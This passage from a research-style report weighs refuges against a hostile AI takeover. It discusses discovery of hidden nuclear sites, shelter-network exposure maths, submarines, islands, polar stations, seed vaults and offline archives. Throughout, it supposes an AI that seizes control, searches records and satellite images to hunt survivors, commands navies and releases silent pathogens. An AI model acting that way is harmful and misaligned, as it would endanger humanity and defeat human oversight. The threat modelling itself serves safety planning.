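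Outside researchers found Iran's enrichment site near Qom almost at once when they knew roughly where to look. The Institute for Science and International Security identified it on the day of the announcement, according to the institute's *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-Purposed*. Images from 2004 and 2005 already showed the tunnels, but nobody outside had recognized them as a nuclear plant, partly because Iran had so many others. An analyst quoted in IPS's *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) said that Iran's military had hundreds of similar tunnels.

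Old images were less reliable for dating the start of the project. In November 2009 the Institute for Science and International Security (2009) concluded from them that work on the enrichment plant had started between June 2006 and June 2007, several years later than the seized documents indicate.

The purpose of another tunnel, at the Parchin military site, stayed secret for longer. Iran dug it to make uranium parts for nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States knew about the tunnel but did not connect it with the nuclear programme until the seized documents showed what it was for. *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, says that major features of the programme went undetected for nearly two decades, although spies and inspectors had found nearly all of Iran's work on producing nuclear material before the documents were seized.

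Iraq hid a much bigger project, a nuclear weapons programme that cost over $10 billion in the 1980s and employed at least 10,000 people, according to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*. Foreign governments did not discover its extent until after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found 30 sites with nuclear activity, of which Iraq had declared one, according to the Washington Institute. The delay was partly because Western governments had not followed up their leads very hard.

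Nuclear inspectors rarely find hidden sites without help. They have investigated undeclared nuclear sites in four states, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that in three of those states, inspectors learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Inspectors can also know that a site exists without knowing exactly where it is. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* cites a November 2025 document according to which international inspectors still did not know the precise location of one Iranian enrichment plant.

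Fugitives leave a much smaller physical trail. The United States took almost ten years after the attacks of September 2001 to find Osama bin Laden, who spent about the last five of those years in a large house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The CIA found the house by following a courier. The house also looked suspicious because it had no telephone or internet connection, so avoiding records can itself be a clue. Eric Rudolph, who bombed the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, hid from a huge search in the forests of North Carolina for five years, until a local policeman happened to catch him looking for food behind a grocery shop in 2003.

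These cases overstate the danger in one way, because they leave out sites that were never found. Suppose each hidden site has a 5 percent chance of being discovered each year. A historian looking back after 20 years would know only about the roughly 64 percent of sites that had been found. Those sites would have stayed hidden for about nine years on average, so the historian would conclude that a hidden site lasts nine years, when the true average is 20.

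These cases also understate the risk of discovery, because the searchers were people. They had too many images to study, borders they could not cross and other things to do. The hiders sometimes had help that a refuge would lack. Israeli officials told the Belfer Center's researchers that Iran had spied on the inspectors and sometimes knew in advance which sites they would ask to visit. An AI could read all the files at once and would be much harder to spy on. It is unclear which error is larger, so we cannot use these cases to estimate a yearly discovery rate for a refuge hiding from an AI.

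### Why more shelters may not help

If one shelter might be found, the natural response is to build several. How well this works depends on whether the AI has to find them separately. Let h be the yearly chance of finding a given shelter, t the number of years, n the number of shelters and c the chance that one shared record exposes them all. The chance that at least one lasts is

P = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − (1 − h)^t)^n]

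If a single shelter has a 20 percent chance of being found each year (an invented figure) and no record exposes it, its chance of staying hidden for ten years is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. With twenty independent shelters, the chance that at least one stays hidden is about 90 percent. But if there is a 90 percent chance that a shared record reveals them all, that figure drops to about 9 percent, slightly worse than for the single shelter.

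| Shelters | Chance that one shared record exposes all | Chance that at least one lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 11% |
| 20 | none | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 20 | 45% | 49% |

For a planned network of shelters, reducing the chance of shared exposure matters much more than adding shelters. Halving that chance adds 40 percentage points, while building another 80 shelters adds one.

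A single breach has exposed many secrets at once before. Half a ton of Iranian files from one warehouse identified several nuclear sites that inspectors had not known about, according to the American think tank FDD (2019). In Iraq, a defector told Western intelligence in September 1991 where to find 25,000 documents.

A list of coordinates is the most obvious way an AI could get from one shelter to others, but a shared funder, architect or supplier of air filters could also lead it to them. So could a shared design, because the AI would know what the other shelters looked like once it had found the first. Shelters that keep in touch by radio are even easier to trace from one to another.

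Twenty builders who had never heard of one another would avoid most of this. But if each left its own records, and those records carried the same 90 percent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one shelter lasted ten years would be only about 19 percent. The builders would also have to leave fewer records, which is difficult for any government that has to account for its spending.

### An AI that cannot search everywhere, or does not bother

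An AI with few robots, or one that needed them for a war, would have trouble following the physical trail. But it could still read records, which could greatly shorten the physical search. If records narrowed the possible shelters to 10,000 sites, 100 robots each checking one site a day would finish in 100 days. Remote or defended sites would take longer, though the AI could also pay people to check sites or deceive them into doing it.

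Losing the records would help survivors much more. If the catastrophe destroyed the data centres and offices that held them, or cut the AI off from them, the AI might have to search the ground after all. A refuge would have the best chance against an AI that caused great destruction before copying every record it might need. But builders cannot count on this, since an AI that planned ahead could copy the records first.

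The AI might also see no reason to look. Iraq's programme survived partly because governments did not investigate it as closely as they could have. Similarly, an AI that regarded a few hundred people as harmless might not search for them, at least until they started to rebuild. But searching records could take a capable AI almost no effort, so even a slight worry about survivors might be enough to make it search.

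Others doubt that hiding matters much. A commenter on *Is it time to talk about AI doomsday prepping yet?*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that AI scenarios mostly end with everyone alive or everyone dead, leaving few in which a bunker would change anything. A reader of *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, an appeal for volunteers, asked instead in what percentage of possible futures a bunker would need to be well hidden to be useful, giving the example of a world war in which automated weapons sought out bunkers. Nobody seems to have produced a good estimate. Secrecy would add little in an accidental disaster where nothing was looking for survivors.

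### Communities that leave few records

The Lykovs, a Russian family of religious dissenters, fled into the Siberian forest in 1936 and lived there for 42 years without outside contact. They had no bank account, phone or building permit, but geologists in a helicopter noticed their garden in 1978.

Their case suggests that people who have never had much to do with the modern economy could leave almost no records. They would still need fields, paths and fires, which would show up in satellite images, now taken of the whole of Siberia every few days. An AI could easily see their settlement but would have no reason to distinguish it from any other remote village.

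A refuge could try to pass as such a village. Teague and colleagues similarly think data centres would be easier to disguise as ordinary industrial buildings than to hide under the sea. The residents of a working farm with a storeroom of tools and books would have good reasons to buy seed and diesel, and they would not have to disappear. But this disguise works only while the AI leaves ordinary villages alone. If it is killing everyone it can find, a deep shelter with few records would be better.

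### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers could test much of the disagreement by giving an AI system commercial satellite images and a large set of business records, then asking it to find closed bunkers whose locations are left out of the data. They would record how many bunkers it found, how long it took and how many false alarms it raised. Clymer's test was similar, but it used only a handful of small data centres and no records. Repeating the bunker search without payroll or phone data would show which records matter most.

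A second test would start with one real shelter and measure how much its records reveal about other shelters by the same builder. The result would replace the invented 90 percent in the calculation above, which affects the answer more than any other number used there.

Researchers could work out a rough discovery rate from past secret sites if they allowed for those that stayed secret. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 nuclear plants from 1939 to 2012 and marks those that states may have built in secret. If researchers added the date when outsiders first learned of each of these, they could estimate how the chance of discovery changed with a plant's age and size. Size may matter a good deal. Iran Watch argues that the 2025 attacks on Iran's known sites would give it more reason to use smaller secret plants, which are easier to hide.

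None of these tests would show whether a future AI would search for shelters, and a far more capable AI could find shelters that the tested system missed. A poor result for the shelters would therefore be more informative than a good one, because if a present-day AI found most of the bunkers from ordinary records, a more capable one almost certainly could too.

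## Submarines, remote islands and polar stations as existing refuges

Some isolated places already hold people and supplies, so they could become refuges with little of the construction that might reveal a new shelter. Missile submarines spend months out of sight, a few islands are weeks by sea from the nearest large port, and some Antarctic stations have no visitors for most of the year. But most of these places depend on the outside world for repairs or supplies, and the locations of the islands and stations are public.

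### Adapting a missile submarine

Turchin and Green base their case for submarine refuges on the American Ohio class. These submarines carry nuclear missiles, and the navy designed them to survive alone through a nuclear war. The reactor powers equipment that makes oxygen and fresh water from seawater. The sea also carries away heat that a bunker would have to release into rock. Turchin and Green expected the class to start retiring in 2029, when a government could convert an old submarine for much less than the price of a new one.

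Their options run from leaving the fleet as it is to building a small underwater town:

| Option | People | Time independent of the surface | Price | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military submarines as they are | about 1,000 | 3–4 months | none | now |
| The same submarines with a second mission as refuges | about 1,000 | 4 months | $1–100 million | 2020 |
| One old submarine, rebuilt | 100–300 | 6 months | about $1 billion | 2025 |
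| One new submarine, designed as a refuge | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion | 2030 |
| A giant "Ark" | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | $20 billion | 2040 |
| About ten special submarines | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion | 2040 |
| The same ten, each with its own port island | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years | $200 billion | 2040–2050 |

The prices are preliminary, and some figures in the table contradict the paper's text. The Ark costs $20 billion in the table but as much as $100 billion in the text. A rebuilt submarine lasts six months in the table, but a later calculation gives an Ohio-class submarine enough supplies for five years. The estimate of $2 billion for a new design also looks far too low. Turchin and Green themselves quote $6 billion for each of the US Navy's next missile submarines, and Britain's programme to replace its four missile submarines will cost about $43 billion,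 according to Altman and Newdick (2026), in *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like*.

Turchin and Green prefer the cheaper options. Navies would give existing crews survival instructions, books and seeds, recruit more women, and load several tons of equipment. This could create 20 to 60 refuges without taking any submarine off military duty, though none would have enough supplies to last for years.

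The paper counted about 38 submarines with ballistic missiles, including 18 of the Ohio class, but four of those 18 carry cruise missiles instead. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) lists around 14 American ballistic missile submarines, 16 Russian, at least seven Chinese and four each for Britain and France. That makes about 45, not counting India's. The Royal Navy (2026) gives a crew of 140 for one of Britain's. If a third of the 45 were at sea with crews of that size, about 2,000 people would be underwater when a catastrophe began.

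### Food for five years in a hull that rusts

The calculation that gives five years replaces an Ohio's missiles with supplies of the same weight:

24 missiles × 59 tonnes = 1,416 tonnes

1,416,000 kg ÷ (155 people × 5 kg a day) ≈ 1,827 days

Five kilograms per person a day is generous, because it includes medicine, clothing and spare parts. Astronauts' rations weigh 1.7 kg a day, and 600 grams of dry rice has about 2,100 calories. But the calculation leaves out volume. A Trident missile is about 13.6 metres long and 2.1 metres wide, so 24 of them take up roughly 1,140 cubic metres. If packed supplies weigh 0.6 tonnes per cubic metre, only about 680 tonnes would fit in that space, enough to supply the crew for 2.4 years, or to feed them for more than 20 years if it were all rice.

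The hull and machinery might not last that long. Turchin and Green put the limit at about five years without an overhaul in port, because seawater corrodes the hull, barnacles grow on it and parts break. Most submarines also use up chemicals to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and several years' supply would weigh many tons. Turchin and Green suggest reducing wear by keeping the submarine still, in deep water near its port, and letting it surface once the worst is over. This might work after an asteroid impact, but an AI looking for survivors would know where the ports were and could see anything on the surface.

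The longest patrol Turchin and Green knew of when they wrote had lasted three months, and British crews have since more than doubled that. HMS Vengeance returned to Scotland on 15 November 2026 after 217 days underwater, beating a record of 205 days set that April, as The Maritime Executive's *217 Days Underwater* (2026) reports. The crew worked six hours on and six hours off and had almost no contact with the outside world, according to Euronews' *217-day underwater patrol of UK's nuclear submarine HMS Vengeance worries experts* (2026). They coped knowing that they would go home, an assurance that people using a submarine as a refuge might not have.

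It is unclear how the crew ate for so long. Navy Leaders' *Royal Navy Nuclear Sub Sets 204-Day Patrol Record* (2025) cites reports that submarines of this class can store food for three to four months. They may have room for more, because in practice only eight of the 16 missile tubes are full, according to Altman and Newdick. By Turchin and Green's method, supplies in the other eight would last 140 people about 22 months, without the navy removing any missiles. Bulky supplies would again reduce that.

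The submarine's condition was less encouraging. Photographs show it covered in algae and rust, with corrosion where sound-absorbing tiles had fallen off. Five years at sea would be more than eight times as long as that patrol. According to UK Defence Journal's *The crisis behind Britain's record-breaking submarine patrols*, patrols are long because when one submarine is stuck in a delayed refit, the others have to stay out longer to cover for it. Vengeance spent at least an extra week at sea because its replacement developed a fault and returned to base for help. A refuge submarine with the same fault might have no base to return to.

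### Who would be on board

Turchin and Green guess that submarine refuges would have a 1 to 10 percent chance of ensuring human survival, depending on the catastrophe, but they do not derive the figure. One reason for caution is that a crew would have included too few women to found a lasting population. In 2016 the US Navy selected 50 women to serve on its Ohio-class submarines, so each patrol would have carried only a few.

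Turchin and Green would like half of each crew to be women. On a submarine used only as a refuge, a few older officers and reactor specialists would run the vessel while younger men and women rotated through. The crew would also include someone trained in IVF to use stored sperm and eggs. Turchin and Green recommend practising recovery on an island, because nobody knows much about how to rebuild a civilisation.

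In the paper's best case, the colony grows from 155 people to several thousand in a century and about a million in three. That requires growth of 2.9 percent a year. The colony would need a lot of luck to achieve this, because the world's population has never grown that fast, even with modern medicine, and by the paper's estimate most of the colony's equipment would be gone within 100 years.

### How navies find submarines

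Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, says navies must assume that satellites can detect submarines in port and on the surface. Satellites lose them once they dive, because sunlight fades quickly in seawater and radar gets almost no echo from anything below the surface. Teague and colleagues point out that satellite images of shipyards can also be used to estimate how many submarines are under construction. Converting an old submarine into a refuge would be visible in the same way.

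Submerged submarines are detected mainly by sound. CSIS's *Non-acoustic submarine detection* explains that passive sonar picks up noise from machinery and propellers, while active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. Submarines have become so quiet that they occasionally collide because neither crew hears the other, so navies increasingly rely on active sonar. Coatings on the hull absorb its pulses, which is why the missing tiles on HMS Vengeance matter. A refuge submarine would probably become easier to detect with each year away from a dockyard.

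A submarine's steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Asia Times reports that magnetic sensors have an advantage over sonar in shallow water such as the Taiwan Strait, where the muddy seabed scatters and absorbs sound. Chinese researchers have tested a more sensitive magnetic sensor hung from a drone, according to 19FortyFive. Submarines also leave heat, flakes of paint and traces of radioactivity in their wake, but CSIS finds that new technology has not made these much easier to detect.

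Nothing can hide the antineutrinos from a submarine's reactor, because these particles pass through seawater, steel and rock. They also pass through nearly every detector. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, estimates how many a detector would register as a submarine went by:

S ∝ P × M × v² / x

Here P is the reactor's full power, M the mass of the detector, v the submarine's speed and x its closest distance to the detector. Halving the speed cuts the signal to a quarter, because the reactor then runs at much lower power. In the Strait of Gibraltar, a 20,000-tonne detector would register an average of 1.6 particles from a passing submarine and 0.1 from other sources. An alarm set to go off at two particles would catch about half of the submarines. Watching the 800 kilometres of sea between Greenland, Iceland and Britain equally well would take about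 133 such detectors. Antineutrinos might therefore reveal a submarine in a narrow strait, but they are unlikely to reveal one waiting in the open ocean.

### Whether AI will make the oceans transparent

Experts disagree about how long submarines can stay hidden. *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, looked ahead to the 2050s. A summary by the ANU School of Cybernetics, one of the institutions involved, says that the advantages of missile submarines "are likely to evaporate" (*Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, 2020).

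Newer assessments of the submarines' ability to stay hidden are more favorable. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only the use of AI to process passive sonar improved detection, and the improvement was gradual. Sanchez thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because any algorithm can extract only so much from noisy and deliberately misleading data.

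A Chinese system for detecting submarines combines data from sonar buoys, underwater microphones and measurements of temperature and salinity. Its developers say that it located submarines in about 95 percent of computer simulations, DW reports. An expert affiliated with the US Naval War College told DW that the real underwater environment is extremely complex and that a fully networked system currently seems optimistic.

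All this research is about navies hunting other navies, and several of its reassuring points do not apply to an AI that has taken over. Stefanick argues that a country can use the new sensors to protect its own submarines, but a lone refuge would have no fleet or coast to protect it. A navy would also have to find nearly all of an enemy's submarines before they could fire, whereas an AI could spend years looking for survivors.

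The cost of finding submarines might also stop being a barrier. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and Stefanick thinks searching it would take enormous military spending. But if an underwater drone could detect a quiet submarine from four kilometres away (an invented figure), about 600,000 drones could cover 30 million square kilometres. That is fewer than the number of robots the factories in *AI 2027* produce in a month. Forecasts that submarines will stay hard to find for several decades also assume that people will develop the sensors at roughly the present pace.

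An AI that controlled a navy's communications might not need to search for its missile submarines, because they have to be able to receive orders and the AI could order them back to port. It would have good reason to deal with them early, since their crews could fire nuclear weapons at its data centres. A converted submarine with no missiles would be less of a threat. Its crew could agree beforehand to ignore all orders, but they would then have to work out for themselves when it was safe to land.

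### Small islands where people could live off the land

A submarine crew eventually needs somewhere to farm, and an island may be the safest place to start. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green recommend an island thousands of kilometres from large settlements, with 100 to 1,000 residents, fertile land, its own energy, a harbour and preferably no airport. It should also have a mountain at least a kilometre high, in case of tsunamis. They think only a few of the world's roughly one million islands would be suitable.

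Turchin and Green's favourite is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It has no airport, and the return trip by ship from Réunion takes 28 days. The main island has fresh water, deep fjords, mountains of over 1,000 metres and, according to the paper, about 3,000 sheep. But only about 45 people live on Kerguelen, all at a scientific station, which is fewer than Turchin and Green's own minimum. It also has no large trees for building boats, so survivors without a ship might never be able to leave.

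Birds could bring flu even to an isolated island refuge, according to the paper. In late 2024 the H5N1 strain reached Kerguelen and killed seals and seabirds there.

Turchin and Green think that a hostile AI might leave harmless groups on remote islands alone, at least at first, because hunting them would take too many resources. Islands without robots would also be fairly safe from a robot virus if the drones it controlled could not fly that far. A forum summary of *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* estimates that islands would make survival possible in probably less than 1 percent of possible catastrophes. Islands are attractive as refuges because many of the buildings and harbours already exist.

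Some islanders are better prepared than any scientific station. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean reject all contact and might not notice the end of industrial civilisation. Arctic peoples know how to live in extreme cold, but many now use rifles and motor boats. Turchin and Green argue for preserving the older skills.

### Islands that closed their borders

Larger islands have universities, hospitals and farms. Turchin and Green think New Zealand could maintain roughly mid-20th-century technology if it were the only country left.

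In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson scored 20 island countries on measures such as food, energy and distance from other countries. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. Their 2023 study of volcanic and nuclear winters, which reduce sunlight and ruin harvests, covered 38 island countries, and the same three did well again, along with Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands. The rankings measure how well a country could feed and run itself, but are little help in judging whether it could avoid an enemy's attention.

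The 1918 flu pandemic provides evidence that quarantine can protect an island. American Samoa closed its ports and had no deaths from the flu. Neighbouring Western Samoa let in a ship from Auckland and lost about a fifth of its people.

COVID-19 was a milder test that involved more places. Australia and New Zealand kept infections very low for most of the first two years, as did China and Western Australia, which have land borders. Baum and Adams, in *Pandemic Refuges*, find that China and Western Australia had little in common politically, but that both had centralised governments able and determined to isolate their territory. People in both places lived fairly normal lives, and trade with the outside world continued.

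The protection did not last. While the paper was under review, China was struggling to contain the Omicron variant and Western Australia decided to open its borders. Opening them was reasonable for a disease that had vaccines and killed a small share of those infected, and people might accept closed borders for longer if the danger were greater. But the evidence covers two years at most.

These places had time to close their borders against COVID-19 because it made people visibly ill within days. An AI could design a pathogen that gave no such early warning. The slow, silent pathogens in *AI 2027* would already be inside the border by the time anyone noticed them. Border controls would work better if an AI released something cruder, or against infections left over after the AI had failed.

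Large islands also rely on imports. New Zealand can easily grow enough food for its people, but it closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its petrol and diesel, so it might struggle to run the tractors and lorries that produce and deliver that food. Its power stations, banks and telephones use the same kinds of networks as those elsewhere, so it is about as exposed to a hostile AI as any other rich country.

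### Polar stations in winter

About 1,000 people spend the winter in Antarctica, compared with about 5,000 in summer. Between 150 and 200 of the winter residents live at McMurdo, the largest station. Around 40 stay at the American base at the South Pole, where aircraft normally stop landing in February and return around the start of November. Concordia, a French and Italian station, has a winter crew of about a dozen and goes nine months without visitors.

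These crews already live much as people in a refuge would. They cannot leave, they have a doctor but no hospital nearby, and they make repairs with stored supplies.

But everything in the store was brought in from elsewhere. Each summer an icebreaker opens a channel to McMurdo for a fuel tanker and a cargo ship. Aircraft and tractor convoys then take supplies on to the South Pole, where the main tanks hold about 450,000 US gallons of fuel, roughly a year's use. The people there grow a little salad under lamps, but the rest of their food is shipped in. If one summer's deliveries failed, the most urgent danger would be running out of fuel, because people would freeze before they starved. They could ration fuel by closing buildings and shutting down telescopes, and might survive a second winter.

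Supply ships can also bring in disease. Antarctica had no known COVID-19 cases until December 2020, when 36 people fell ill at a Chilean base that a navy ship had recently visited.

Polar stations would be almost impossible to hide. Every station is on public lists, and in winter a heated building on the Antarctic ice is one of the easiest targets for a thermal satellite to detect. The stations' best protection would be that an AI had no use for their locations.

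The far north is more promising because families live there all year, hunting and fishing. Turchin and Green suggest expanding a simulated Mars base on Devon Island, in the Canadian Arctic, into a self-sufficient settlement. They point out that if people cannot build one there, they certainly cannot build one on Mars. The base now has room for six people in summer and cannot grow its own food.

### Which places suit which AI outcomes

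| Place | Endurance without supplies | People | Visibility to an AI | Ability to restart farming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarine | 7 months on record, perhaps 5 years with extra supplies | 140–155 | low at depth, high in port or on the surface | none until the crew lands with seeds and tools |
| Kerguelen | possibly indefinite, from sheep and the sea | about 45 | high, but may not attract interest | grazing and perhaps a few hardy crops |
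| New Zealand | indefinite for food, much shorter for fuel | about 5 million | very high | farms already working |
| Antarctic station | about a year, perhaps two with rationing | a dozen to 200 | very high in winter | none outdoors |

A submarine works best as a refuge from a violent attack that ends within a few years because the AI fails or runs out of power. It is also the only one of the four refuges with a real chance of hiding from an AI that hunts survivors, at least while the AI has few underwater drones and cannot call the crew home.

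Remote places such as Kerguelen could serve as refuges if an AI took over but ignored people who did no harm. Residents could live there for generations as long as the AI left them alone, but they could not safely rebuild industry.

Countries such as New Zealand would be most useful after humans had defeated an AI but lost much of the world's infrastructure. They have enough people and skills to restart industry, and hiding would no longer matter. Polar stations add little in any of these cases, though their crews could wait out a crisis that ended before the next supply ship was due.

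Combining a submarine with an island refuge would cover more outcomes than either alone. Turchin and Green propose basing a refuge submarine at a remote island with a bunker and stores, so that the crew could wait out the attack underwater and then land where tools and seeds were ready. The landing would be the most dangerous moment, since a nuclear submarine docked at a nearly empty island would be easy to see from space. If the crew wrongly believed the AI was no longer active, they would lose both the submarine and the island.

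## Offline archives of technical knowledge

A submarine crew that landed on a remote island with tools and seeds would still need to know how to use them. A recovery archive could supply that knowledge if the medium lasted, survivors could read it without modern equipment, the contents suited what they could make, and somebody knew where it was. Existing projects have made the most progress on making the medium last.

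### How long the media last

Magnetic tapes and hard drives degrade after a few years or decades, according to Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026). Good paper can last 500 years if it stays dry, and survivors need only know the language to read it. Denser media can last longer, but most need machines to read them.

Microsoft's Project Silica has the longest tested lifetime for large amounts of data. It uses very short laser pulses to make hundreds of layers of tiny marks inside a glass plate 2 millimetres thick. The method used to work only in pure fused silica, which few suppliers make. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* describes how it now works in borosilicate glass, the material of oven doors, with one camera in the reader instead of three or four. A plate of this cheaper glass holds 2 terabytes instead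 of 4.8 (Black 2026, *Project Silica*), which is still enough for about 18 copies of the English Wikipedia with pictures.

Nobody has waited 10,000 years to check the claimed lifetime. The researchers heated the glass, measured how fast the marks faded, and extrapolated to ordinary temperatures with the Arrhenius equation:

k = A e^(−E/RT)

Here k is the rate of fading, T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant, and A and E are constants found by experiment. The result holds only if the process that erases the marks in a hot oven is also the main cause of fading at room temperature. It does not cover physical damage, such as from dropping the plate.

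Reading the glass takes a precise microscope and a machine-learning program that turns the images back into data. Survivors of an AI catastrophe would need a small AI model to read their archive, although a program that classifies marks is far too limited to threaten anyone. People preparing for such a catastrophe probably couldn't buy a plate. The research project ended in 2025, and Black says the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product. TechRadar's *Microsoft's latest glass storage breakthrough promises to hold data for 10,000 years* reports that writing a full 4.8-terabyte plate takes more than 18 days and that Microsoft has not committed to further development.

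| Medium | Lifetime | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Good paper, kept dry | 500 years or more | daylight |
| Archival film | 500 to 1,000 years, claimed | a lens for pictures of pages; a camera and computer for data |
| Recordable optical disc | perhaps 50 years | a working drive and computer |
| Etched metal | thousands of years, intended | a microscope |
| Glass | over 10,000 years, from heating tests | a precise microscope, a computer and decoding software |
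| DNA sealed in silica | about 2,000 years at 10°C, from heating tests | a sequencing machine, fresh chemicals and a computer |

Survivors would need most archived technical knowledge within a few decades, so paper lasts long enough in nearly every case. Digital media that last longer would matter if recovery took many centuries, but by then nobody may have a computer to read them.

### What the archives hold

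The Arctic World Archive keeps film in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard. The technology company Piql opened it in 2017, and it became an independent foundation in 2025. History of Information (2020) reports that the permafrost should keep the vault below freezing even if the power fails. Piql's *Protecting World Memory* describes the film as independent of any particular technology, which is true of pictures of pages but not of computer files. The film stores those files as dense patterns of dots, which survivors would need a computer to decode.

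The Arctic World Archive holds mostly heritage. BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works* explains that customers pay to store what they value. Customers have included the Vatican Library, Norway's National Museum and the software site GitHub. Some of GitHub's code would help people rebuild AI. The largest deposit so far came from more than 25 organisations in February 2026 and included research on food security alongside historical and institutional records, according to Arctic World Archive's *Largest deposit on Svalbard*.

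The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, keeps its Manual for Civilization, a library planned to hold 3,500 books, in a San Francisco bar. Long Now Foundation's *What books would you want to restart civilization from scratch?* counts about 1,400 approved titles and 1,007 books on the shelves. 7x7's *Social Club* still described 3,500 as a goal in 2024. Only one of the library's four categories covers practical skills such as midwifery, growing food and forging tools. The others are history and futurism, science fiction, and great works of literature, philosophy and religion. The foundation says it wants to start a conversation about what civilisation needs, not to predict an apocalypse.

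The foundation also makes the Rosetta Disk, a palm-sized metal disc with 13,000 microscopic pages in more than 1,500 languages. The disc might help people in the distant future read other documents, but it would not teach them how to make anything.

Offline copies of Wikipedia are far more common. Kiwix, a Swiss project that packages websites for offline use, released a new English copy in August 2025, its first in a year and a half. Kiwix's *Habemus Wikipediam* gives its size as about 110 gigabytes for 7 million entries with images, which fits on a memory card. The images are compressed, and Kiwix admits that full-size ones would make medical and repair guides much more practical. Under its own rules, Wikipedia is also not an instruction manual. Kiwix used to offer WikiHow's step-by-step guides but deleted them after WikiHow asked it to, because AI companies were harvesting them as training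 data.

*The Knowledge*, a 2014 book by the scientist Lewis Dartnell, is closer to what survivors need. It covers farming, basic chemicals, materials, medicine and power, and explains which discoveries make others possible. A single volume has little room for detailed instructions, but any village library could afford it.

Lifeboat Foundation's *InfoPreserver* proposes a larger collection sorted by what survivors can do. Its lowest level, A0, covers staying alive, A2 covers making the first power and materials, and A5 covers technology with many prerequisites. Each document goes at the lowest level where it becomes useful. Independent groups would each keep the whole collection, about one terabyte of printable files, and print as much as they could afford. At roughly 100 kilobytes a page, a full printout would fill 20,000 books of 500 pages, so most groups would have to choose which documents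 to print.

### The seed vault and its withdrawals

No text can replace a lost crop variety. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault stores duplicates of seeds from other collections. It held 1,401,285 samples in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026).

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault is the only archive here that has been used to recover from a disaster. ICARDA, an agricultural research centre, lost access to its gene bank near Aleppo during Syria's civil war. NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025* records that ICARDA withdrew 38,073 samples from the vault in 2015, 54,354 in 2017 and nearly all of the 24,064 that left it in 2019. ICARDA grew new seed in Lebanon and Morocco and sent duplicates back. By the end of 2025 it had 124,658 samples in the vault, more than it had withdrawn.

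ICARDA had trained staff, laboratories, land and working airlines. Survivors without those would first have to reach Svalbard, where a typical sample holds only about 500 seeds. If each wheat seed yielded 30 more, 500 would become 13.5 million after three harvests, enough to sow about four hectares. Seeds also die eventually, and NordGen warns that gene banks will have to replace the older samples. It has begun a 100-year experiment on 14 crops, with the first germination tests due in 2030. Its staff have put film labels listing the contents on the boxes, so a visitor could identify the seeds without the vault's database.

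### Would a tiny population have any use for modern books?

Hanson's case for stocking a refuge with hunter-gatherers rests on the economic point that the value of a tool or skill depends on what else is nearby. A nuclear engineer's skills, for example, are worth millions in a rich country but nothing in a poor one. Hanson compares a refuge full of modern goods to the unsuitable medicines, books and computers that charities send to poor countries. He argues that a hundred people would mostly have to repeat the steps their ancestors took, hunting and gathering until there were enough of them for simple farming, and returning to industry only when the farming population was large and dense.

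Even if all went well, a group of 100 people growing by 1 percent a year would need about 1,160 years to reach 10 million. Meanwhile, people would have to keep copying and teaching books whose contents they could not yet use. Kelvin Long, a writer on interstellar travel who has proposed an artefact to help reboot civilisation, thinks unwritten knowledge could disappear by the third or fourth generation, as memories of the old world turned into myth.

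But some modern knowledge needs hardly any industry. Doctors worked out only in the 1960s that drinking clean water with the right proportions of sugar and salt can save most people who would otherwise die of cholera, and the recipe fits on one line. Boiling water, washing hands before delivering a baby and rotating crops with beans or clover also need very little industry. Our ancestors lived for thousands of years without knowing about germs. Hanson seems right about machines and most engineering textbooks, but wrong if he means that a small group would gain little from any modern book.

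His objection also applies mainly to tiny groups. If humans defeated an AI but lost their power grids, millions of people would still be alive near workshops and mines, and a textbook on rewinding electric motors would be useful within weeks.

### Making penicillin from written instructions

Written instructions could help survivors make penicillin, for example. They would grow the mould on the surface of a sugary broth for a week or more, then filter the broth, cool it, add acid and shake it with a solvent such as ether, which takes up the penicillin. Shaking the solvent with slightly alkaline water moves the penicillin into the water and leaves many impurities behind. Freeze-drying this solution gives a powder.

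Instructions for extracting penicillin fit on a page, but scientists once lacked part of them. In 1932 a London team led by Harold Raistrick got penicillin into ether but lost it when they evaporated the ether. Norman Heatley, at Oxford, later thought of moving it from the ether back into water. A sentence describing this step could have saved scientists about eight years.

Some of the skills needed to make penicillin are hard to write down. Beginners would have to recognise the right mould among others that look like it, keep out bacteria that destroy penicillin, tell from its look and smell when a culture has gone wrong, and judge when to harvest. Photographs help, and video would help more, but InfoPreserver excludes video so that everything in it can be used on paper. People would mostly learn these skills from their own failed batches or from someone with experience.

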